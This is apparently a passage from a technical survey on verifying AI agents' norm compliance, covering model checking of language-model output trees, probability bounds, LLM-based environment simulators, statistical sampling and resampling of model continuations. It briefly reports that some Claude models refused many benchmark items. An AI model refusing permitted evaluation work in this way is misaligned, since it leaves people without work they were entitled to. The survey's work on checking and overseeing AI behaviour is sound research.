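The choice of reading changes the social agent's score by up to 32.3 points, more than the gap between this agent and the oracle. A planner that enforced a different reading would also have behaved differently, and rescoring cannot capture that difference. In about 18 per cent of the social agent's runs, part of the cube crossed the forbidden cell during a push but never rested there. The planner checks the cube's position only between pushes, so some of these violations may come from the timing of its checks.

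The rules apply to single predicted pushes, not to sets of histories. A push passes if its predicted end position is legal, even if every later push from there would break a rule. The world model predicts one result per push, so a push with a 10 per cent chance of sliding into the centre is treated as either legal or illegal. The social agent's tree excludes forbidden branches. The deviant agent's tree keeps them, so when that agent breaks a rule, an evaluator could check whether the tree also contained a legal way to the goal. Finding none would prove little, because the planner samples only some of the possible pushes.

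*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a kind of pruning that does consider sets of histories. For each action a in a state s, a model checker such as Storm computes

η_H(s,a) = the highest probability, over all policies that start with a, of satisfying a formula for the next H steps.

In Pac-Man, the formula might be "no ghost catches the player". If the player enters a dead end with a ghost close behind, the next step may be safe even though no policy can survive the next ten steps. A single-step check allows that move, but η₁₀ is 0, which rules it out. Computing η requires explicit probabilities and labels, which the robot's latent world model does not provide.

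## Language-model continuations as a tree of prefixes

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The texts it could write after a given prompt therefore form a tree with known probabilities. A model checker can work on this tree without a hand-written MDP or a learned world model. The difficulty is that most forks in the tree separate different wordings rather than different actions.

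### Prefixes as moments

Each state of the tree is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far. A token t leads from the prefix s to the longer prefix st with the probability P(t | s) that the model gives it. The probability of a continuation is the product of these:

μ(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁ | prompt) · P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

The resulting Markov chain is a tree without any unrolling, because each prefix contains everything that led to it. The earlier checks on language models as memoryless policies used one reply per state of a hand-written MDP, whereas here the text itself is the state. Prefixes only get longer, so the chain has no loops, and a model checker can compute the probability of reaching a label in one pass from the leaves to the root.

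A program labels each prefix by reading its text. If it applies the label "address" to every prefix that reveals a customer's address, a model checker can test whether the chain satisfies the formula P≤0.05 [F address].

The chain describes a model together with a rule for picking tokens. At temperature 1, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier tokens, and higher ones flatten the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which reduces the tree to a single path.

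A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives over a billion two-token continuations. Every practical method therefore leaves out most of the tree, and what we can prove with it depends on how it accounts for the missing part.

### LLMCHECKER

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a small part of the tree with a tool called LLMCHECKER. The user sets a probability threshold α, a maximum number of tokens k and a length L. The user also supplies a function that scores a text with a whole number, for example for gendered words. Starting from the prompt, the tool does the following:

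1. Score the current text and store the score in its state.
2. Take the next tokens in order of probability until they add up to at least α or there are k of them.
3. Add a state for each extended text, reached with the model's probability for that token. Send the remaining probability to a final state, the sink.
4. Repeat the procedure for each new text until it has L more tokens than the prompt.
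5. Pass the chain and a PCTL formula to Storm.

After "The player won because", Mistral-7B had a 0.0365 probability of reaching a text with a male score within five tokens, and a 0.0030 probability of reaching one with a female score. After the first words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 0.33 probability of writing something very close to the original, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B.

The tree grows quickly even with few tokens per step. Three tokens at each of 10 steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves and 88,573 states in all. Two runs with these limits built only 3,906 and 20,953 states, because one or two tokens were often enough to reach the threshold of 0.6. The Mistral chain, with up to 15 tokens at each of five steps, had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check.

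Gross and colleagues describe their results as exact, but they are exact only for the pruned process. With α = 0.8 and five steps, the branches that the tool keeps may hold as little as 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of the probability, and even less if 15 tokens fail to reach the threshold at some steps. With α = 0.6 and 10 steps, they can hold as little as 0.6 per cent. The sink could therefore contain enough female-scored text to reverse the comparison for Mistral.

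A result of zero can be even less informative. BERT and Gemma-7B had probability 0 for both male and female scores only because neither model produced useful text from that prompt.

### Bounding the pruned probability

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, turn the missing probability into an explicit margin of error. Their program drops any token with a probability below 0.5 per cent and any path whose total probability falls below 0.0001. Every path in the resulting chain ends in one of four ways:

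- "success", a complete output
- "low probability", where the program pruned the path
- "invalid", where the text broke the output format
- "truncated", where the path reached the limit of 20 tokens

Let φ be a property that only complete outputs can have. If P_D is its probability in the chain and P_M its true probability under the model, then

P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(low probability) + P_D(invalid) + P_D(truncated).

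The lower bound holds because each path in the chain is a real continuation with its true probability. The upper bound assumes that everything the program cut off would have had the property. If no continuation can repair a broken format, the "invalid" term drops out.

They tested the method on a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. Six features, such as holes and surface finish, define 7,840 possible parts, and the model outputs a sequence of operations such as milling or grinding. Eight versions of the model were trained on between 1 and 70 per cent of the parts. The researchers built a separate chain for each test part of each version, making 37,554 chains in all.

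The version trained on 15 per cent of the parts planned all 5,488 of its test parts correctly under greedy decoding. But pruning removed an average of 9.3 per cent of the probability from its chains, all of it on paths that greedy decoding never takes. A loss of only 0.65 per cent to unlikely alternatives at each of 15 tokens would compound to 9.3 per cent.

### What a missing violation proves

Manufacturing convention requires a shaping operation first, then any cutting, then any finishing. For the 15 per cent version, the model checker found no plan that broke this order for any test part. Spieker and colleagues warn that this does not prove there are no violations, because the pruned paths may contain some. By the theorem, the probability of a misordered plan lies between 0 and 0.093 on average. These bounds do not settle whether a norm that allows a probability of at most 0.05 is met,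 even though test accuracy was perfect.

The pruned probability also varies between parts. In a sample of 50, it was above 0.12 for a quarter of them. Five rounds of restoring the largest pruned branches lowered the median from 0.090 to 0.067, which is still too high. The version trained on 70 per cent of the parts has a lower average, 0.026. Lowering the token threshold to 0.01 per cent reduced that average to only about 0.019, because the remaining pruned probability is spread over many very unlikely continuations.

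Requirements are easier to certify than prohibitions because the probability of correct plans in the chain is already a lower bound. The 15 per cent version provably follows the order with probability at least 0.9 for 57.6 per cent of its test parts, and the 30 per cent version does so for 97.1 per cent. For the 30 per cent version, this share stays at 97 per cent or more at temperatures up to 1 but drops sharply at 1.3, so an operator who changes the temperature needs to repeat the check.

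A search that finds a violation gives firmer evidence. For the version trained on 1 per cent of the parts, the program extracted the most probable misordered plan for one part. The plan starts with grinding, a finishing operation, and has probability 0.0035. Greedy decoding would never have produced it, but repeated sampling eventually would.

The same asymmetry affects a second study, of a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. A chemistry program checked whether each complete string described a possible molecule. Spieker and colleagues report that 110 of 200 prompts never led to a valid molecule, but the chains show only that no valid molecule survived the pruning. For the other 90 prompts, complete strings had an average probability of 0.248 and valid molecules 0.084. The theorem therefore places the true average for valid molecules between 0.084 and 0.836.

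Searching in a better order can narrow such intervals. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always expands the most probable unfinished text. It separately sums the probabilities of complete responses that satisfy a rule and of those that break it, so the true probability of compliance lies between the first sum and 1 minus the second. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves every text above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

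They applied the method to prompts designed to elicit toxic text, with responses of at most 32 tokens. A prompt counted as safe if the response was non-toxic with probability at least 0.9, and as risky otherwise. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method proved 74 of 300 prompts safe and 93 risky, and left 133 undecided. Toxicity suits this kind of search because the rule counts a response as toxic if any prefix of it is. Once a prefix is toxic, all its continuations are too, so the search doesn't need to expand that branch of the tree any further.

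### Is a token a choice?

In the manufacturing model, each operation is a single token, so a fork in the tree is a fork between operations. Ordinary text rarely works this way. Suppose a language model drives the courier, and a search has found these replies at the depot:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Take the short route" | 0.40 |
| "Take the long route" | 0.15 |
| "Short route" | 0.22 |
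| "Long route" | 0.10 |
| Not explored | 0.13 |

"Take" can lead to either route, so the fork between "Take" and "Short" at the first token is not a choice of route. The fork after "Take the" is closer to a choice of route, and researchers can locate such forks by resampling from each token. But "Take the short" could still continue "route only if the gate is open", so the token "short" does not determine which route the courier takes.

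A standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so in the unpruned tree almost every prefix can still lead to both compliance and violation. If the stit operators are applied to single tokens, almost every claim that the agent guarantees compliance is therefore false. Almost every violation also counts as avoidable, because the agent could nearly always still have complied until it broke the norm.

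Pruning produces the opposite error. If the model assigns the long route a probability of 0.003 at the decisive fork, a threshold of 0.005 would remove that route and make the violation look unavoidable. The model may also assign some probability to "fly over the area", which the courier cannot do. Which actions are available depends on the courier's surroundings rather than on the model's probabilities.

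It is also unclear whether the random draw counts as the agent's choice. The network computes only the probabilities, and a separate program, the sampler, draws a token from them. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this separation to determine what a model would have written if part of the text had been different. It represents each draw in Gumbel-Max form, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Reusing the same random numbers with the altered text isolates the effect of the alteration.

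If the agent consists of the network and the sampler, the draw is something the agent does, like tossing a coin to pick a route. If the agent is only the network, every draw is chance and the tree contains no choices. Probability bounds are the same either way. To judge whether an outcome was avoidable, an evaluator can take the choice points from a list of available actions instead of from the sampler, so that the long route counts as open to the courier whatever random numbers came up.

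It can be unclear when a model that reasons before answering has made its decision. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning texts from two such models and then bounded the probabilities of the answers that could follow each text. When the reasoning contained a decision to refuse a toxic request, the answer was rarely risky (in 5.8 and 3.0 per cent of cases for the two models). When the reasoning contained a draft of secure code, the final answer still had more than a 10 per cent chance of being insecure in 22 and 49 per cent of cases. An evaluator who treated the draft as the model's decision would often be wrong about the final answer.

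### Grouping tokens into actions

The probability of an action a is the total probability of all the replies that amount to it:

P(a) = Σ μ(s), over all replies s that a parser maps to a.

In the table above, the short route has a probability of at least 0.40 + 0.22 = 0.62, and at most 0.75 if all the unexplored replies also choose it. If every reply leads to one of the two routes, the courier's risk of entering the protected area, 0.02 + 0.08q, lies between 0.0696 and 0.08. Both figures exceed the bound of 0.05, so the courier breaks the norm whichever of the two routes the unexplored replies choose. Grouping can therefore answer a question that the prefix tree alone cannot, but this calculation again relies on a hand-written model of the road.

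The result depends on how the parser groups the text:

| Unit of action | What counts as an alternative | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token | any other token | treats different wordings as different actions |
| String from a closed list | any other string on the list | excludes actions missing from the list |
| Complete tool call | any other call the tool accepts | may treat equivalent calls as different |
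| Feature of the reply | any reply without the feature | needs a reliable classifier |
| Whole response | any other response | hides choices made within the response |

A closed list gives the clearest choice points, because a program can block every token that would lead away from the listed strings. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) describes a way to do this for lists of up to about 100,000 strings. However, blocking tokens changes the policy. Suppose only "long route" and "short route" are allowed. The unconstrained model gives "long" a probability of 0.6 and "short" 0.2, and it follows "long" with "route" 10 per cent of the time and "short" with "route" 90 per cent of the time. It is therefore three times as likely to produce "short route" as "long route", at 0.18 against 0.06. If the program rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens at each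 step, "long route" has a probability of 0.75, because "route" must follow "long". An evaluator therefore has to check the constrained model, since the unconstrained model can rank the actions differently.

A closed list of actions suits an agent that presses buttons but not one that writes emails. Pona, Kazemi and Du (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that a language-model agent's actions are often implicit in its text and that a token's meaning can change with context. They group outputs by high-level features that matter to the user. For a norm against threats, the relevant feature might be whether an email contains a threat, however it is worded. The evaluator has to choose the features with the norm in mind, because grouping by politeness might put threats and refusals together.

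Even when an evaluator groups two replies at a choice point, it should keep their prefixes as separate states unless they are bisimilar, or at least close enough for the norm in question. The model conditions on its earlier wording, so it may act differently after "Short route" than after "Take the short route, but watch for fog".

### Text the agent did not write

An agent's transcript also contains text from other sources, such as search results, error messages and replies from customers. A language model can assign probabilities to this text too. If an evaluator extends the tree past the end of a tool call, the model will generate a made-up tool answer, and the tree will include it among the agent's possible actions.

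*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent's actions from the environment's responses. The agent picks an action based on the history so far, and the environment then changes its hidden state and returns an observation. A usable tree has to alternate in the same way, like the decision and chance nodes of Stochastic MuZero. The agent's probabilities apply only to the text it writes, so the probabilities of replies must come from another source. A customer's reply needs a third kind of node because it reflects another agent's choice.

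The log contains the environment's real replies along the branch the agent took. An evaluator can sometimes restore a copy of the environment and try the actions the agent didn't take. When that is impossible, a second language model can simulate the environment.

### Language models as simulators

Long and colleagues tested such simulators in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and SciWorld, which simulates science experiments. An agent tried each task once in the real game and once in a simulated one. The researchers then took the agent's actions from the simulated game and replayed them in the real one. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

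| Game | Simulator | Real game | Simulation | Replay in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Prompted model | 93 | 97 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93 | 88 | 85 |
| SciWorld | Prompted model | 85 | 92.5 | 45 |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85 | 87.5 | 60 |

Agents appeared to succeed slightly more often in the prompted model's simulation of ALFWorld than in the real game, but almost none of the solutions found in the simulation worked in the real game. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the game does not support. The simulator reported that the object was in place, and everything afterwards was consistent with that false report. An evaluator relying on such a simulation could likewise blame an agent for rejecting an alternative that never existed.

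Long and colleagues' own system, Trace2Env, compiles recorded interactions into a reference work on how the environment behaves. The simulating model consults this reference, keeps an explicit record of the current state and proposes changes, and a program checks the changes before accepting them. If the state record does not mention an object, the system treats the object's presence as unknown. Trace2Env is much more faithful, but Long and colleagues acknowledge that it can reproduce only what the recorded interactions reveal.

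Training a model for the task also helps. According to *From Word to World* (2025), fine-tuned models had a success rate on replay that was 91 to 96 per cent of the real one in three structured text games, but such models tended to drift in open-ended environments. Their consistency also depended on how closely the agent's behaviour matched the training data. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) measured drift over long interactions. Its diffusion models passed 96.8 per cent of checks on the simulated state in the first five turns and 91.7 per cent after turn 25. For conventional models, the pass rate fell from 96.1 to 89.4 per cent.

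Changes to the environment's hidden state are the hardest part to predict. In *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), seven models received the full state and the code of the tool that the agent had called. All of them predicted the resulting state almost perfectly when nothing changed. When one or two entries changed, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the state right in only 22 per cent of cases, although its message to the agent was right in 80 per cent. With seven or more changes, it got the state right in 4 per cent. These figures may understate the models' ability, because the models answered without extended reasoning and exact matching may penalise them for details such as clock readings. Even so, a convincing reply is poor evidence that the predicted state is correct.

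*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 single replies after a real history. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.6 per cent correct, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1 per cent. The average success rate across all the models was 43.5 per cent when the action changed nothing, about 27 per cent when it changed only things it named, and 5.1 per cent when it also changed things it did not name.

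That last figure matters for norms because many prohibitions concern side effects, but it probably overstates how hard side effects themselves are. Almost all of those test items were long artificial audits in which a single wrong value made the whole answer count as a failure. Four Claude models also refused many items, which the benchmark scored as failures. In one audit, Grok 4.6 mistook a hidden value of 89 for 262 and then applied every rule correctly to the wrong number. As in the household game, a reader could not have detected the error from the answer alone.

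*EnvSimBench* and *GlobeBench* each compare one predicted reply with one correct reply, so they do not test whether a simulator gives the right probabilities when several replies are possible. A simulator could describe both of the courier's routes convincingly and still put the risk of entering the protected area at 0.05 for each, when the true risks are 0.1 and 0.02. Replaying its solutions in the real environment can confirm that an alternative works, but a single replay would not reveal the true risks.

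## What sampled rollouts can establish

An evaluator needs many replays to tell how risky an action is. Most agents and environments have too many states for a model checker to enumerate, so the evaluator can only run them and count the runs that break a norm. How much these counts can establish depends on whether the evaluator can start runs at any chosen moment or only at the beginning.

### How many runs a probability needs

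Statistical model checking estimates probabilities from random runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the system k times under a fixed policy, with independent random draws.
2. Check whether each run has the property.
3. Use the share of runs that have it as the estimate.
4. Compute a confidence interval around the estimate.

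A method is sound at 95 per cent confidence if, whatever the true probability, at least 95 per cent of the intervals it produces contain it. One sound method, the Okamoto bound, requires

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs, where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. For an error of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, this is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a huge system needs no more runs than a small one. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision.

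Halving the error quadruples the Okamoto number. If the courier always takes the short route, its risk of entering the protected area is 0.1. An error of 0.025, which takes 2,952 runs, is small enough to show that this risk exceeds the 0.05 bound. If the true risk were 0.049, showing that it is within the bound would require a much smaller error, and so about 7.4 million runs.

The textbook interval is not sound because it relies on a normal approximation. If the courier makes 50 trips by the long route, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them enters the area. The textbook interval then has zero width, so the route appears perfectly safe. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same result runs from 0 to 0.071, so the route may or may not meet the 0.05 bound. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools that choose the number of runs to reach a requested precision, and only two used a provably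 sound method by default.

Some obligations depend on expected values, which are harder to estimate because a rare outcome can dominate the average. In one example from Budde and colleagues, a nominal 95 per cent interval based on 500 runs contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time. No method can guarantee an interval unless the size or influence of extreme rewards is limited. An evaluator who compares the courier's routes by sampling therefore must know how bad the worst outcome can be.

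### Claims about the states along the way

Each run provides one value, such as whether the courier entered the area. Some norms also concern the risks the courier faced on the way. Suppose that it should stay where a return to the depot remains likely:

P≥0.9 [G P≥0.8 [F depot]].

This formula requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the courier passes only through states from which it returns with probability at least 0.8. The evaluator has to start new runs from every state the courier visited, because a single successful return may have been luck and doesn't establish that return was likely from each of those states.

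If a trip passes through 50 states, and the evaluator samples 18,445 trips and 18,445 runs from each state on each trip, the total is about 17 billion runs. With a 5 per cent chance of error at each state, most trips could have at least one wrong verdict. Limiting the chance of any error on a trip to 5 per cent means allowing a 0.1 per cent chance at each state, which raises the number of runs from each state to 38,005.

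The evaluator can save runs by accepting a larger error where the probability is far from 0.8. Storing the verdict for each state also helps if trips often pass through the same states. But this gives up an advantage of statistical model checking, which normally needs very little memory because it does not store the states it visits.

### Sampling other strategies

More runs of the same policy provide no information about actions it never takes. If the courier takes the long route on 1 per cent of its trips, 18,445 trips include only about 184 by that route, which is enough to estimate the route's risk to within 0.1. The estimate will be misleading if the courier takes the long route only in clear weather.

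Many statistical model checkers handle choices by picking every action with equal probability. For the courier, this gives a risk of 0.06, which is not the risk of either route. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, instead test many complete strategies. A 32-bit number σ stands for each one. In a state s with n available actions, the program combines σ with s, applies a hash function H, which scrambles its input into a number, and takes action number

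(H(σ.s) mod n) + 1.

The same σ always gives the same action in the same state, so the program can follow a strategy without storing a table of its choices. The program draws many values of σ at random and runs statistical model checking on each resulting strategy.

One safer strategy is enough to show that some of the agent's risk was avoidable, but a random sample of strategies can easily miss it. Suppose the agent has two possible actions in each of ten states, and compliance requires one particular action in each state. A random sample of 1,000 strategies then has a 62 per cent chance of including a compliant one. With 20 such states, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent.

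Testing many strategies also increases the chance that one looks safe by luck, so D'Argenio and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error among the strategies. For 1,000 strategies and a total chance of error of 5 per cent, the Okamoto bound requires 52,984 runs per strategy to estimate each probability to within 0.01.

Their method can also evaluate a strategy on several objectives at once. An evaluator could use it to check whether the courier could have kept its risk below 0.05 while delivering most of its parcels. This avoids comparing the courier with one that stays safe by never leaving the depot. The method produced useful results for some models too large for Storm's exact multi-objective analysis.

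### What copying a state makes possible

Strategies sampled from the start of a run can show that a violation was avoidable at that point. To judge a later decision, or a norm about risks during the run, the evaluator has to return to a particular moment and continue from it more than once.

Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing*, studied what a tester can learn about a process by saving and restoring its state, which is equivalent to copying the process. They treated the process as a black box with a button for each action. When the tester presses a button, either it goes down and the process moves at random to a new state, or it stays up.

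*Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues, 2005) gives an example with two processes. In the first, button *a* leads to a state in which *b* works with probability 1/2. In the second, *a* leads with equal probability to a state in which *b* always works or to one in which it never does. Pressing *a* and then *b* succeeds half the time in both processes. If the tester instead presses *a*, copies the state and presses *b* on each copy, both presses succeed with probability 1/4 in the first process and 1/2 in the second. Repeating this test 119 times is enough to tell the two processes apart with 95 per cent confidence.

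The same test distinguishes the two foggy towns described earlier, even though they produce identical histories. If the evaluator copies the courier just after it sets out, the probability that both copies enter the protected area is 0.01 in the first town and 0.1 in the second.

Larsen and Skou proved that two states are bisimilar exactly when every test of this kind gives the same observations with the same probabilities. If two states are not bisimilar, some test distinguishes them, and repeating it enough times makes the chance of a wrong answer as small as the tester wants. However, the tester cannot tell from the theorem which test to run, so failing to find a difference does not prove that two states are bisimilar.

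The proof requires the tester to control the actions and copy any state it reaches. It also assumes that every transition probability is a multiple of some fixed positive number. Van Breugel and colleagues later removed this assumption and extended the result to continuous states. According to *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Systems* (2020), most systems met in practice satisfy this "minimal deviation assumption".

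A tester who cannot copy the process can learn less about it. In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes* (2007), Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager prove that finite statistical tests that only observe runs cannot distinguish processes with the same trace distributions (probabilities of observable sequences).

An evaluator cannot tell choice from chance just by copying a courier. The copies split between the roads whether the courier picks its route at random or a random gate picks it. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to control the courier's action separately from its surroundings.

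### Where an evaluator can return to a choice point

| System | Can the evaluator return? | What repeated runs estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable simulator | yes | risks in the simulated world | the simulation may be wrong |
| World model | yes, to a latent state | risks the model predicts | the latent state may omit relevant facts |
| Language-model prefix | yes, for the model's text | what the model goes on to write | the prefix does not restore the surroundings |
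| Agent in the real world | no | average risks in similar situations | situations that look alike may differ |

A resettable simulator comes closest to meeting Larsen and Skou's assumptions, but the evaluator must restore the agent's memory along with the environment. The simulator must also draw new random numbers after each reset, because restoring the random number generator would make both copies produce the same result. The first process in the example would then pass the copying test half the time and look just like the second.

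Drawing more samples from a world model reduces only the sampling error. If the model wrongly gives the long route a risk of 0.12, 18,445 rollouts will accurately estimate that wrong figure. If its latent state does not record fog, copies made on a foggy road and on a clear one will behave alike.

For a language model with fixed weights and sampling settings, the prefix determines the probabilities of everything the model writes next. An evaluator who has the whole prefix, including any reasoning that the provider hides from users, can therefore copy the model's state by resubmitting that text. This does not restore anything outside the model, such as a deleted file or a customer's mood.

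In the real world, the evaluator can assign routes at random on many deliveries and compare the results. This gives a reliable average risk for each route, but not the risk at a particular moment. If fog had already settled on the short route on Tuesday, the courier's risk that day was 1, even though the average is 0.1.

### Resampling language models

Because prefixes are easy to copy, researchers have used resampling to locate the points at which a model's answer changes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks:

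1. The model wrote one answer, the base path.
2. At each position, the researchers listed up to ten of the likeliest tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5 per cent.
3. They inserted each alternative and sampled 30 continuations.
4. A second language model extracted the final answer from each continuation.

The researchers then used a statistical test to look for "change points", where the distribution of final answers shifts abruptly along the base path. They also estimated a "survival rate", the probability of completing the text without drawing a token that greatly changes this distribution. For a question with two possible answers, a change from 50–50 to about 92–8 would be large enough.

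| Task | Type | Answers with a change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | symbolic reasoning | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | symbolic reasoning | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | mathematics | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | mathematics | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | question answering | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | question answering | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | story writing | 7% | 0.27 |

Some of these "forking tokens" were unsurprising. In a question about an actress, the correct answer was the most likely one until the model wrote the wrong name, after which it nearly always gave the wrong answer. Others were trivial, such as punctuation marks. In one word problem, the most likely answer switched between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the next token was an opening bracket or "by". No one would call this bracket an action, so a forking token is not necessarily a choice point in the normative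 sense.

The survival rates are probably less reliable than the individual examples. Thirty samples estimate a probability only to within about 0.25 at 95 per cent confidence. Bigelow and colleagues also weight each sample by its own probability, even though more probable texts already appear more often in the sample. One probable text can therefore dominate an estimate, and some apparent forks may be noise. Larger samples would take much more compute, since each base path already required about a million tokens.

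Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, examined whether a model can still change course late in its answer. They measured the "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens, which usually falls as a text gets longer. They also cut off MMLU answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new endings. Accuracy fell substantially, and more sharply at the later position. They conclude that the model had committed to a line of reasoning and that late deviations cause errors.

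Resampling alone does not explain this drop in accuracy. If a model writes a prefix by ordinary sampling and then samples a new ending with the same settings, the complete text has the same distribution as one written in a single run, so its average accuracy should be the same. A real drop must come from some other difference, such as how the researchers selected the prefixes, set the sampler or combined the answers.

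Later results also suggest that late resampling need not reduce accuracy. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) had models write up to 2,048 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. They then sampled 32 continuations from the point where the model was supposedly least confident and took a majority vote. The table compares this method's accuracy, in per cent, with that of a majority vote among 32 answers sampled from the start. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

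| Model | AIME 2024, start / fork | AIME 2025, start / fork | GPQA-Diamond, start / fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1 / 81.8 | 75.4 / 75.6 | 62.1 / 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.0 / 86.0 | 83.3 / 82.4 | 66.9 / 62.1 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 77.8 / 77.0 | 62.6 / 66.6 | 67.3 / 70.1 |

Forking used 3 to 30 per cent fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by between −4.8 and +4.0 points. It is less clear whether low confidence identified the best places to fork, because the printed formula selects the position of greatest confidence unless the software reverses its sign. The formula picks the position where the ten most likely tokens have the lowest average log-probability, and that average is lowest when one token has nearly all the probability.

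### Is a forced branch something the model could have done?

After a forced token, the model continues exactly as it would have if the sampler had drawn that token, so the branch is natural in this sense whenever the token had some probability. But an evaluator could force a token that the model would almost never write, so Bigelow and colleagues required forced tokens to have a probability of at least 5 per cent.

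They also point out that a person who means to say "hotel" but says "hole" will correct the slip, whereas a language model may continue with a story about a hole. A forced branch therefore shows how the model continues from the new text, not what it would have written if it had planned that alternative from the start.

Text that the model didn't write can also change how it behaves. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply, then fell again as the model continued. An evaluator's wording is less extreme, but it may still create a context the model would rarely produce by itself. Suppose the courier's model has written a paragraph in favour of the short route and the evaluator adds "Take the long route". The model may treat this as a mistake and return to the short route.

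A more natural method is to resample from before the argument began and keep only the continuations in which the model chooses the long route itself. If it does so with probability 0.003, the evaluator needs about 333 samples for each continuation kept. These continuations show how the model behaves when it chooses the long route, but whatever led it to choose that route may also affect what it does later.

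A branch can establish avoidable risk even if it is not natural, as long as it begins with an action that was available to the agent. If the courier's risk is lower after the evaluator forces the long route, "take the long route, then continue as usual" is a safer strategy, and the extra risk of the short route was avoidable. A high risk after forcing is harder to interpret. If the model turns back half the time and then takes the short route, its risk is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.06. This exceeds the 0.05 bound, although a courier that stayed on the long route would have complied, with a risk of 0.02.
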